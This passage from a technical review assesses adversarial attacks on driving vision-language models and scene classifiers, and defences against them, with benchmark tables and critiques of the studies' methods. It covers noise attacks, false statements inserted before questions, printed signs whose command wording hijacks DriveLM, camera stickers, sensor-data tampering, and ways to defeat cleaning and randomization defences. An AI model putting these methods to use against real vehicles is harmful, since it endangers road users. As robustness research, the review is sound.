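| Traffic | 54.91 | 48.34 | 51.52 | 50.60 | 47.13 |
| Time | 44.12 | 36.85 | 38.51 | 35.41 | 36.30 |
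| Scene | 45.70 | 46.32 | 43.38 | 37.56 | 38.18 |
| Objects | 30.24 | 29.35 | 32.06 | 23.94 | 16.67 |
| Description | 43.17 | 34.80 | 34.55 | 37.47 | 32.99 |
| Final score | 44.88 | 44.54 | 41.49 | 38.53 | 34.67 |

CAD had the largest effect overall. It lowered the weather score by 14 points and the scene score by almost 8, although ADvLM lowered the time and scene scores slightly more. Answers about objects had the largest drop, losing 45% of their score. CAD's noise covers the whole frame, but its effect evidently isn't limited to questions about the whole frame.

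The same noise also lowered the scores of general-purpose VLMs. GPT-4o's final score on the Dolphins questions dropped from 47.61 to 33.90, the largest loss of any model compared, while that of LLaVA, an open model, dropped from 45.50 to 36.90. GPT-4o also wrote the false descriptions and graded the answers. It dates from 2024, so its result is not a good guide to the commercial models of late 2026.

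CAD also succeeds when the attacker and Dolphins use different encoders. When Wang and colleagues replaced CLIP with BLIP, another model that matches images and text, Dolphins' final score was 34.74, practically the same as with CLIP. But the weather score fell from 36.75 to 28.39. Such a large change in one category, with almost no change in the final score, is a reason for caution about the exact weather figures.

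### What the lower scores mean

Dolphins scored low even before any attack, with a clean weather score of about 51 out of 100. That isn't directly comparable with the roughly 80% that ordinary classifiers reach on BDD100K, but a system that scores this low would be a poor source of weather labels anyway. The two papers also report different clean scores. For time of day, they are 39.71 and 44.12, a gap ten times as large as ADvLM's effect on that category in its own white-box test. The question sets are not identical, because Zhang and colleagues expanded theirs.

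The most surprising result is the weather score under transferred FGSM, which rose from 51.14 to 71.59. The noise must have changed many answers, mostly for the better. It may have pushed Dolphins towards a common answer. If most of the clips show clear weather, as most BDD100K images do, noise that made the model answer "clear" more often would fix more answers than it broke. The score could then rise even if the model got every rainy clip wrong.

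The budget is large, too. A limit of 0.1 allows each pixel value to change by about 25 grey levels out of 255, roughly three times the largest budget in the test of scene classifiers proposed above. Changes of that size can be visible on a plain sky or an empty road. Wang and colleagues also tried smaller budgets with a slightly stronger version of CAD, and found these final scores:

| Budget ε | Grey levels | Dolphins | DriveLM |
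|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.88 | 53.55 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 40.48 | 48.16 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 39.73 | 47.36 |
| 0.06 | 15 | 37.76 | 47.67 |
| 0.08 | 20 | 35.57 | 46.96 |

For Dolphins, a perturbation of five grey levels caused almost half the drop seen at 20 levels, and for DriveLM it caused about four fifths. So a much fainter pattern also affects the answers, but these figures combine weather with the other categories.

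The final DriveLM score combines five measures, so it can fall even when accuracy, which counts right answers, stays the same. In the main experiment, CAD lowered the final score from 53.55 to 46.32, but accuracy was 70.00 both before and after. The whole drop came from the other four measures, mostly from one that checks whether the answer matches the right objects. Accuracy was either 70.00 or 71.43 for every attack in the comparison. That would fit a test with only 70 questions scored for accuracy, in which no attack changed the number of right answers by more than one. Some answers may still have changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right, leaving the total about the same.

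Wang and colleagues then ran CAD in a simulator and on small robot cars, where the outcome is a route or a collision rather than the wording of an answer.

### Closed questions

A question with a fixed set of answers avoids most of these problems. *AutoTrust* (Xing, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested six VLMs on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about driving images. Its white-box attack compared the probabilities of the possible answers, which turns the VLM into a classifier, and ran ten steps of PGD with a budget of 16 grey levels. Its transfer attack used the same budget but computed the noise in 100 steps on Llama 3.2, a general-purpose VLM from Meta.

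The table shows the results for CoVLA-mini, one of the five question sets. GPT-4o wrote the CoVLA-mini questions from detailed descriptions of Japanese street scenes, so they are probably the closest of the five sets to scene labels, although they also cover objects.

| Model | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Minimum success rate, white-box | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 69.77% | 2.40% | 97% | 67.02% |
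| GPT-4o-mini | 71.71% | – | – | 66.62% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 52.99% | 16.70% | 68% | 53.36% |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 33.71% | 3.40% | 90% | 33.48% |
| Dolphins | 56.18% | 3.20% | 94% | 54.76% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 25.25% | 13.11% | 48% | 25.25% |

The minimum success rates are calculated from the two accuracies, as they were for the weather classifiers of Yang and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini has no white-box result because its parameters are secret.

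White-box PGD cut the accuracy of LLaVA and Dolphins to 2% or 3%. Accuracy this low means that the attack steered the models to a wrong answer in nearly every case, since they would have guessed right more often if the noise had only destroyed the information in the image. This is the best evidence that an attacker who knows a driving VLM's parameters can control its answers about a frame, and the attack used a smaller perturbation budget than ADvLM or CAD.

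Transferred noise had a much smaller effect, lowering GPT-4o-mini's score by about 5 percentage points and Dolphins' by 1 to 2. The two models' losses on the other question sets were also mostly small, the largest being 7 points for Dolphins. At a similar budget of 15 grey levels, CAD lowered Dolphins' result on a mixed score by 7 points. The comparison is loose because the two attacks used different stand-in models, but losses in wording may explain part of the difference.

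Xing and colleagues rank EM-VLM4AD, the smallest model, as the most resistant to the white-box attack. On another dataset, NuScenes-MQA, its accuracy was 48.22% on clean images, 48.22% under transfer and 48.35% under white-box PGD. A model that gave the same answer to every question of a certain type, whatever the image showed, would produce figures like these, and it would be useless despite being perfectly robust. Tests of scene labels should therefore check that a model's clean answers depend on the image before stable accuracy is counted as robustness.

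An attacker can also target a vision-language model through its text input, which a fixed classifier does not have. When Xing and colleagues put a false statement before each CoVLA-mini question, accuracy dropped to 39.96% for GPT-4o-mini and 31.04% for Dolphins, far lower than with transferred noise. Defences for driving VLMs, such as *NutVLM* (2026), therefore have to protect the text input as well as the image.

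### Noise on objects and moving regions

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, leave most of the frame unchanged. They use captions to pick the most relevant frames of a video, find the objects in them with a detector, and add noise of up to 32 grey levels inside the objects' bounding boxes. They then add more noise where the boxes have changed from one frame to the next, to disrupt the model's understanding of motion. They computed the noise on other models and then applied it to the target models.

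An attack counts as successful if the model's descriptions before and after it share fewer than half of their words, measured as the number of words that appear in both descriptions divided by the number that appear in either. The table shows the success rates on 800 videos from BDD100K.

| Model | FGSM | PGD | Object boxes | Boxes and moving regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 25.2% | 47.2% | 32.6% | 71.0% |
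| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.4% | 44.8% | 45.0% | 84.2% |
| Dolphins | 18.1% | 36.2% | 46.9% | 46.2% |

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a scene label has changed. If an attack changes only "sunny" to "rainy" in "A sunny day on a busy city street with parked cars", the two sentences share 9 of their 11 distinct words, an overlap of 0.82, and the attack counts as a failure. "The car waits at a red light" and "The vehicle has stopped at a traffic signal" mean nearly the same thing, but their overlap is 0.25, so an attack that changes one to the other counts as a success.

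In one published example, Dolphins first described a car that moved forward and then stopped. After the attack, it described a car that was driving forward. The overlap was 0.27. The example shows a change in the description of the car's motion, but it has no information about the weather or the type of road.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues compared one clean answer with one attacked answer per video. A model may phrase its answer differently each time, so some of the attacks counted as successes could reflect ordinary variation. Asking the same question twice about each clean video would show how often answers change without an attack. Such variation may account for a good deal of FGSM's 18% to 35% success rates.

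The cause of the large gains from adding noise to moving regions is also unclear. The second round of noise lowered the frames' similarity to the originals from 0.93 to 0.82 on a standard index, so the gains on Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL may come from the additional noise rather than from the disruption of motion.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues conclude that Dolphins' training on driving data may have made it more robust than the two general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues, using their mixed scores, found that Dolphins was among the two least robust models in their comparison. The two studies used different attacks and different measures. A model that tends to reuse the same phrases would look robust by word overlap even if the important word in each phrase had changed.

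### Does a scene answer depend on the objects or on everything else?

Bin Jahlan and colleagues restrict their noise to objects because they expect background and sky to contribute little. That may be reasonable for questions about traffic, but it is probably wrong for weather, since much of the evidence comes from the sky, the road surface and visibility. When Narayanan and colleagues blanked out vehicles and pedestrians in Honda Scenes, their weather classifier improved. Noise inside the object boxes would not change the best evidence available to such a classifier.

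Even for general descriptions, their results don't show whether whole-image noise works better than noise in object boxes. If their PGD baseline covered the whole frame, as PGD normally does, then whole-image noise did better on Video-LLaVA, equally well on Qwen2.5-VL and worse on Dolphins.

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, though again not for weather. It describes a contest in which teams attacked a DriveLM model and a second model, Dolphins, whose identity they did not know. One team found that confining its noise to object boxes lowered the attack's score by about a quarter or more, even though the questions were mainly about objects and actions. Another team improved its score slightly by allowing more noise on objects than on the sky and background, but it still perturbed the whole frame.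 The first team's comparison used only 20 scenes and its own approximate score, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

If noise over the whole frame works better even for questions about objects, it should have at least as large an advantage for questions about weather or time of day. A tester could check this by making three versions of each frame with the same noise budget, placing the noise inside the object boxes, outside them or everywhere. Because the boxes usually cover much less of the frame than the background, a fourth version should perturb a piece of background equal in area to the boxes. The tester would then ask closed questions about weather, time of day and road type in several wordings, and count how many answers changed from right to wrong. The controls would be random noise, as in the test of scene classifiers, and repeated questions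 on clean frames.

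## Experiments on defences

Some defences change the model itself, while others clean the image, look for signs of tampering or take a vote over many altered copies of the frame. Four driving studies from 2025 and 2026 test such defences, but only two involve answers about the scene. *NutVLM*, by Peng and colleagues, covers Dolphins' answers about weather, time of day and type of scene, and *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles with Vision-Language Models*, by Fime, Hossain and colleagues (2025), covers captions of driving scenes. The other two cover narrower tasks. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Chen and colleagues, deals with stop signs and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, by MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), deals with traffic signs,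 lane centring and vehicle detection. Much of the remaining evidence comes from ordinary photographs.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the model learns from perturbed images with their correct labels. Chen and colleagues write the goal as

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where f_θ is the model with parameters θ, L is the loss, and E is the average over training images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, which is to choose parameters that keep even this worst loss low.

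Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate the solution. For each batch of images, they run an attack such as PGD on the current model, then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes eleven gradient computations instead of one, but the finished model runs as fast as one trained normally.

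Training with FGSM needs only two gradient computations per weight update, but the trained model can look much more robust than it is. For example, on a rainy frame, the model's score for "rain" might start 2 points above its score for "clear", fall to 1 point below it after the pixels move four grey levels in the FGSM direction, and be 1 point above it again after eight. With a budget of eight levels, FGSM takes a single step of eight, where the label is still "rain", so the attack fails. PGD moves two levels at a time and finds the wrong label on the way. FGSM training does nothing to correct this error at smaller perturbations, because nearly all its training images are perturbed by the full budget.

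A network can also learn to recognise the FGSM pattern itself. The attacker computes the pattern from the correct label, so the pattern can reveal that label. Either effect would produce high accuracy under FGSM and low accuracy under PGD. The KITTI retraining was tested only with FGSM, so both effects could be present without showing in the results.

The robustness of vision-language models also depends on the wording used in adversarial training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that perturbations computed against one caption template often fail against richer descriptions, and that training on these perturbations produces a less robust encoder. A driving VLM adversarially trained with only the question "What is the weather like?" may therefore be vulnerable when the question changes.

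Chen and colleagues retrained OpenPilot's driving model, which estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, on 9,600 attacked video frames. The attacks changed only the region around that vehicle. Before retraining, Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, caused an average error of 34.45 metres for vehicles within 20 metres. The error fell to 16.83 metres after training on FGSM frames and to 5.84 metres after training on a mixture of four attacks.

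Training on random noise reduced the error to 7.43 metres, less than half the error left by FGSM training. This is surprising because random noise should offer little protection against a fresh PGD attack. Chen and colleagues appear to have computed the attacked frames once, on the original model, and reused them to test the retrained ones. If so, they measured only how well the old attack transfers to the retrained models, and a new attack computed against those models could cause larger errors.

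The stop-sign results are also hard to interpret. Before any defence, FGSM reduced the detector's average precision to 72.65%, but Auto-PGD left it at 95.09%. A many-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step attack with the same budget, so Auto-PGD probably wasn't working properly on this task. High scores against it after retraining are therefore weak evidence that the retraining worked. Training on one kind of attack could also make the detector more vulnerable to another. After training on sticker attacks, its average precision under FGSM fell from 72.65% to 40.78%.

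Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) found that putting more weight on robustness raised accuracy on small photographs under attack and lowered it on clean ones. MohajerAnsari and colleagues found a large loss on traffic signs. Adversarial training raised one classifier's accuracy on signs with misleading shadows from 56% to 69%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 95% to 74%. A second classifier's accuracy rose from 23% to 60% under attack and fell from 96% to 68% on clean signs. If a weather classifier with 80% clean accuracy also lost 21 points, it would mislabel about four in ten clean frames.

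### Robust encoders and fine-tuned VLMs

Many VLMs use CLIP to process images, so developers can adversarially train this encoder without changing the language model. TeCoA perturbs an image so that its features no longer match the right caption, then trains the encoder to restore the match. FARE works without captions. It trains the encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same features as the original CLIP gave the clean image, so an existing language model can still use them. Sim-CLIP trains the encoder to give the clean and perturbed versions of an image similar features.

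Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, compared two of these encoders in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using white-box PGD with a budget of two grey levels. VQA-v2 contains questions about photographs, and ImageNet-D tests object recognition in generated pictures.

| Encoder | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, PGD | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
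| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |

Both encoders prevented most of the damage. Clean accuracy on VQA-v2 fell by 3.4 points with FARE and 7.5 with TeCoA, much less than the sign classifiers lost. However, the perturbation budget was small, and neither test set is specific to driving scenes.

*Sim-CLIP* (2024) reports that its encoder reduced the success of targeted attacks from 100% to 0% for perturbations of four grey levels, again on general images. Fime and colleagues compared ordinary CLIP, TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP on driving images, under targeted and untargeted attacks, and found Sim-CLIP the most robust. Of the tests of robust encoders, this is the closest to scene labelling, because the captions describe the driving scene. But the ranking may differ for closed questions about weather or time of day.

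MohajerAnsari and colleagues argue that VLMs may not need adversarial training. They fine-tuned six VLMs on traffic signs, steering directions and vehicle detection, then tested them on three physical-style attacks: shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflage on vehicles. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell by about 8.7 points on average. Conventional networks for the same tasks lost between 33 and 73 points.

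The comparison favours the VLMs if the attacks were designed to fool conventional networks. MohajerAnsari and colleagues took all three attacks from earlier work on such networks and do not describe computing any of them on the VLMs. Xing and colleagues computed their perturbations on the VLM under attack and reduced LLaVA and Dolphins to 2% or 3% accuracy. VLMs may resist only attacks made for other models, which would explain both results. NVILA, the newest of the six VLMs, took 80 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre processor, compared with 851 for LLaVA-7B, so running a VLM alongside the usual perception software is becoming practical.

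### Cleaning the image

Cleaning is meant to remove the perturbation before the model processes the frame. JPEG compression discards fine detail, a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. Randomization varies the resizing, padding or noise applied to each image to disrupt perturbations that depend on exact pixel values and positions.

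*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) points out that cleaning methods assume a perturbation looks statistically different from a natural image. The paper's attack on driving maps uses a generator trained on real road scenes, so its changes leave little unusual detail for a filter to remove. Whole-frame noise fits the assumption better, but drizzle and the grain of a night image do too, so a filter could erase some of the evidence for the correct scene label.

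Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps, clean frames more thoroughly. The software adds enough random noise to a frame to mask the perturbation, then runs the model to remove the noise and restore a plausible picture. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Divide and Conquer* that adding equal noise to every pixel also damages the parts of the image that were fine, which can itself cause wrong predictions.

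Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on distance estimates under Auto-PGD. A positive error in the table means that the model overestimated the distance to the vehicle.

| Cleaning method | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | – |
| Median filter | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | about 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | about 20 ms |
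| Randomization | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | about 20 ms |
| Diffusion (DiffPIR) | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 1–2 s |

With randomization, the model made almost the same errors under every attack, and even under harmless random noise. It placed near vehicles about 5 metres too far away and distant ones more than 20 metres too close. It was probably giving middling estimates because it could no longer estimate distance well, so the apparent fix for nearby vehicles is probably misleading. A scene classifier that output "clear" for every frame would fail in a similar way.

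DiffPIR takes one or two seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 to 56 metres. This makes it too slow for emergency braking, but perhaps not for classifying the weather. Newer methods are faster. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reports 1.08 seconds per image, 47 times faster than the previous best method, and *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds.

The effect of JPEG compression varied between experiments. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45% to 68% on VQA-v2 and from 25% to 51% on ImageNet-D. But when Peng and colleagues tried it on Dolphins, it lowered the average score at every attack strength and on clean frames. It also made MohajerAnsari and colleagues' sign classifiers 8 to 12 points less accurate under the shadow attack, probably because compression removes fine detail, which blurs the sign but leaves the shadow in place.

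An attacker who knows the cleaning method can account for it when computing the perturbation. The attacker can compute gradients through a median filter, just as through resizing. The rounding in JPEG has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can apply the real compression to the image and then compute the gradient as if the compression had changed nothing. Against randomization, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws to find a perturbation that works on most of them. A test that reuses perturbations computed for the undefended model measures only whether the cleaning disrupts those particular perturbations.

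### Detecting perturbed frames

A detector is meant to recognise perturbed frames so that the vehicle can ignore their labels. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP to compare each image with a fixed set of general text prompts. They condense the similarities into 43 numbers. These measure how strongly the image matches each group of prompts, how consistent the matches are across related prompts, how far they differ from those for clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network computes a suspicion score from these numbers.

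Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured detection performance as the chance that a perturbed image scores higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 50%. On small photographs under PGD, this was 98.9%. It fell to 82.4% in a separate comparison where the attacker also optimised the noise to avoid detection. Some other details of the two tests differ, but the drop was similar on a second dataset, from 98.0% to 86.0%.

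Even at 98.9%, the detector would raise many false alarms on the road. In a similar test with ordinary PGD, it caught 92.9% of perturbed images with its threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean ones. At that rate, a vehicle that checked one frame per second would get 180 false alarms an hour, and if attacks are rare, nearly all alarms would be false. Fog or heavy snow might cause more false alarms if the clean training images contained little of either. The check took 29 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor.

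NutVLM detects attacks and then tries to correct for them. It divides the frame into blocks, reconstructs each one with a network, and checks where the reconstruction errors fall. Errors concentrated in one region suggest a patch, which it covers in grey. Errors spread across the frame suggest a whole-frame perturbation, in which case it leaves the image unchanged and adds a few words to the question, chosen using CLIP to make the question match the image better. In the published example, the added text is mostly nonsense, such as "remncar" and a row of exclamation marks.

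Peng and colleagues tested NutVLM on Dolphins with noise from CAD, the attack that reverses "safe" and "unsafe". The table shows scores on clean frames and under the strongest of four attack levels.

| Question | Clean, undefended | Clean, NutVLM | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, NutVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 47.75 | 51.14 | 35.40 | 38.50 |
| Time of day | 36.79 | 37.96 | 40.47 | 45.28 |
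| Scene | 47.45 | 48.97 | 46.69 | 47.03 |
| Traffic lights | 62.20 | 63.20 | 59.03 | 54.77 |
| Objects | 37.04 | 41.12 | 33.82 | 35.84 |
| Description | 38.96 | 38.61 | 36.44 | 28.96 |
| Average | 45.03 | 46.83 | 41.98 | 41.73 |

NutVLM raised the weather score by 3.10 points under attack and by 3.39 points on clean frames, so the attack lowered the score by about 12 points with or without the defence. NutVLM is supposed to leave clean frames unchanged, so the gain on them must come from false alarms or from random variation in the answers. False alarms are plausible, since the detector correctly sorted only 72% of driving images into clean, patched and wholly perturbed.

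The averages in the last row are calculated from the six scores above them. Under the strongest attack, NutVLM's average is slightly lower than the undefended model's. Peng and colleagues give the undefended average as 40.86 instead of 41.98, which makes NutVLM's average the higher one. Their headline improvement of 4.89% equals the average gain of 1.06 points against whole-frame noise plus a gain of 3.83 points against patches. They measured the gain against patches on other questions with a different score.

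NutVLM did better against ordinary PGD, raising Dolphins' average from 40.27 to 45.90, about the same as on clean frames without the defence, although it lowered the average slightly under FGSM. Wang and colleagues designed CAD before NutVLM existed, and it does nothing to evade the detector, although Peng and colleagues describe it as an adaptive attack. An attack on the full system would also target the correction, which relies on CLIP's output for the perturbed frame, and CAD already uses CLIP to compute its noise. The correction reduces the speed only from 0.46 to 0.44 frames per second, but at either speed each frame takes more than two seconds.

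### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change a label. The developer usually trains the classifier on noisy images. To label a frame, the software makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

The proof works because an attacker can shift the noisy copies only slightly. If the perturbation is small compared with σ, the copies of the attacked frame come from almost the same distribution as the copies of the clean one, so the vote can't change much. If a share p of the copies get the winning label, the label is safe against every perturbation with an L2 norm below

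R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. In the worst case, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 reduces the winning share from 99% to 91%, a norm of 1.0 reduces it to 63%, and a norm of 1.16 reduces it to 50%, where another label could draw level.

A certified radius of 1.16 is small for whole-frame perturbations. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 12.2, roughly ten times the radius. Spread evenly, the certified change is about three quarters of a grey level, less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Yang and colleagues report certificates of similar size in their work on weather and road-surface labels. A perturbation outside the radius may still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that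 it will.

More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the scene. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 127 grey levels. To certify a norm of 12.2 with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, or five times the whole range from black to white. On smaller images, the same radius covers more of the perturbation. At 64 × 64 pixels, a change of 8/255 has a norm of only 3.5, and the radius certified with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 is a third of that. Day and night might still be recognisable at that size under heavy noise, but drizzle probably wouldn't be.

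Certification also takes time, because the software has to estimate p from samples. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies are labelled "rain", p is at least 0.976 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the certified radius from 1.16 to about 0.99. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual can be enough, with little loss. But at Dolphins' speed of 1.34 seconds per answer, even 1,000 copies would take 22 minutes if processed one at a time. The software also has to sort a VLM's answers into fixed labels before it can count votes, and the proof by Seferis and colleagues requires a limit on how often this sorting makes errors.

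Xu and colleagues' method, PDA, applies the idea of voting to the question instead of the image. A language model rephrases the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. For weather, the simpler questions might include whether the road is wet and whether there are drops on the windscreen. PDA then combines the VLM's answers. On VQA-v2, it raised accuracy under PGD from 44.5% to 75.4%, but it offers no proof of robustness. In another test, it increased the time per image from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds.

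Unlike Peng and colleagues, Xu and colleagues attacked their own defence, averaging the gradient over rephrasings, over simpler questions, or over both. The lowest accuracy on VQA-v2 was 70%, so the defence kept most of its gain. But the attack that averaged over both was weaker than either of the others, leaving accuracy at 74%. This suggests that the search had not found the best perturbation, and a better one might reduce accuracy further.

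### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test of a defended scene classifier would attack the undefended classifier first and then the defended one, using the same frames, perturbation budgets and scene labels. The tester would recompute every perturbation against the complete defended system, taking gradients through any cleaning step and averaging over any randomness. If the system includes a detector, the attack should try both to change the label and to avoid an alarm. The tester should report how much accuracy each version loses under attack, so that a general improvement like NutVLM's on clean frames does not count as robustness.

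The tester should check the attack too. More steps or a larger budget should never make it noticeably weaker, and with an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall close to zero. The tester should also try perturbations computed on other models. If these lower accuracy more than the white-box attack does, the defence probably hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the weakness.

Testers should break down clean accuracy by weather type, road type and time of day, because cleaning and smoothing could remove the signs of light rain while leaving night frames unaffected. They must also count rejected frames against accuracy. If a classifier labels 80% of clean frames correctly and its detector rejects 5% of all clean frames at random, the vehicle gets a correct label for 76%. Cross-checks with other sensors or votes over several frames might recover some of the missing correct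 labels, but testers should first measure the image defence without them.

Finally, the tester should measure the total time per label on a computer that fits in a car. Most reported times for these defences were measured on data-centre or workstation processors.

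## Tests with real cameras, light and weather

An attacker outside the car can't set every pixel of a camera frame, because nobody can repaint the sky and distant background that fill much of it. *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) and *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) both raise this objection to digital attacks on driving models. Both groups printed their perturbations instead, and their outdoor results were very different.

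### Printed patterns outdoors

Kong and colleagues trained a network to redraw a roadside sign so that it looked almost unchanged to a person but misled a steering model for the whole drive past it. In their KITTI scenes, the sign filled between 0.6% and 6% of the frame. In digital tests, the redrawn signs shifted the average steering angle by up to 21.85 degrees. They then pasted printed versions onto real roadside objects, drove past them and analysed the recorded video, where the average shift reached 19.17 degrees.

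Nesti and colleagues attacked segmentation models with three kinds of patch. They made the first for one fixed position in the image. They made the second with expectation over transformation, which optimises a patch over many random changes in size, position and noise so that it still works when the view changes. They fitted the third to the exact geometry of one billboard in the Carla simulator. The table shows how well the regions predicted by one model, BiSeNet, overlap the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower score means a stronger attack.

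| Test images | Random patch | Fixed position | Varied views | Fitted to the billboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded streets (Cityscapes) | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.45 | – |
| Simulated billboard, scene 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Simulated billboard, scene 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Simulated billboard, scene 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The fixed-position patch had the largest effect when the researchers pasted it into recorded images, but almost none on a simulated billboard. A tester who had only pasted it into images would have greatly overestimated its effect on a billboard. Even the patch fitted to the billboard had a clear effect in only one of the three scenes.

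For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues printed a 1-by-2-metre poster. It changed the predicted labels nearby but not in distant parts of the frame, and its effect weakened with distance from the camera. They illustrate this with an example image and give no score. They also had trouble finding a quiet street corner where the model worked well without the poster, and the weather changed during the day.

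The difference in task may explain part of the gap between the two studies. A poster mostly affects how a model labels nearby pixels, so it can't easily disrupt the segmentation of a whole street. A steering model, like a scene classifier, computes one output from the entire frame, and one strong local pattern may be enough to change it. But the success of such a patch wouldn't show that a faint change to every pixel is possible outdoors.

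Signs with readable words are even less like whole-frame perturbations. Researchers in the CHAI study optimised the wording, colour and placement of signs that gave commands to vision-language models. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, these attacks succeeded 81.8% of the time on DriveLM. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, describes how colour affected a "Proceed" sign, which failed in black on neon green but worked in yellow on a darker green. The model treats the words as an instruction, which a fixed weather classifier cannot do.

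### Changing the data behind the camera

The objection about the sky applies only if the attacker has to change the scene itself. An attacker who can alter the data between the camera and the model can change the sky as easily as any other part of the image. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* assumed this kind of access, through a hijacked control unit.

*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) examines malicious code that alters sensor outputs inside the vehicle, and notes that major suppliers have already exposed vulnerabilities to such code. It tests attacks in simulators and on recorded data under two practical limits. The attacker sees only part of the vehicle's information, and the altered data must still fit the structures that protect the sensor's integrity.

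This route gives the finest control, because an attacker can change a single pixel value by a single step. A 1280 × 720 colour camera at 30 frames per second produces about 83 million values per second, and applying a universal pattern takes only one addition per value.

Where the change enters the data also matters. A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture, and may change brightness, remove noise and merge exposures. These steps may alter a pattern added before the processor, but one added afterwards reaches the model almost intact, apart from any resizing or compression. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attacks on the sensor interface, the processor's settings and image scaling. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes an attack that fooled a classifier behind one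 image signal processor but not behind others, so a pattern calculated for one camera may fail on another.

The best physical evidence for this route is the experiment described earlier with the attacks on Dolphins, in which Zhang and colleagues fed noisy camera images to a real test vehicle. Because the noise was added digitally, the experiment shows what happens once an attacker has access, but not how hard access is to get. An attacker with that much control could also replace the frame with an old recording or overwrite the label. The main advantage of a faint perturbation is that a person who later reviews the footage would see nothing wrong.

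### Stickers, films and extra lenses

An attacker who can touch the car for a short time can put something on the camera. The same object then affects every frame, including the sky. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on a mostly transparent sticker and fixed it over a lens. The dots are so close to the lens that they are far out of focus, so each one appears in the picture as a soft, translucent spot. Within a spot, each pixel value becomes

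new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × colour of the dot

where α is the dot's opacity, which fades towards the edge. In one of their illustrations, α reaches 0.3. At that opacity, a dot with a value of 50 changes a pixel value of 200 to 155. That is a change of 45 grey levels, far more than the 8 that digital tests often allow, although the soft edges make it hard to notice.

The attacker could use up to ten dots and choose a position and one of ten colours for each. That makes about 30 free choices, compared with 150,528 for an attacker who controls every value of a 224 × 224 image. Li, Schmidt and Kolter knew the classifier's parameters and searched for a single arrangement of dots that would make it mistake one kind of object for another, such as a keyboard for a computer mouse, from many angles and distances.

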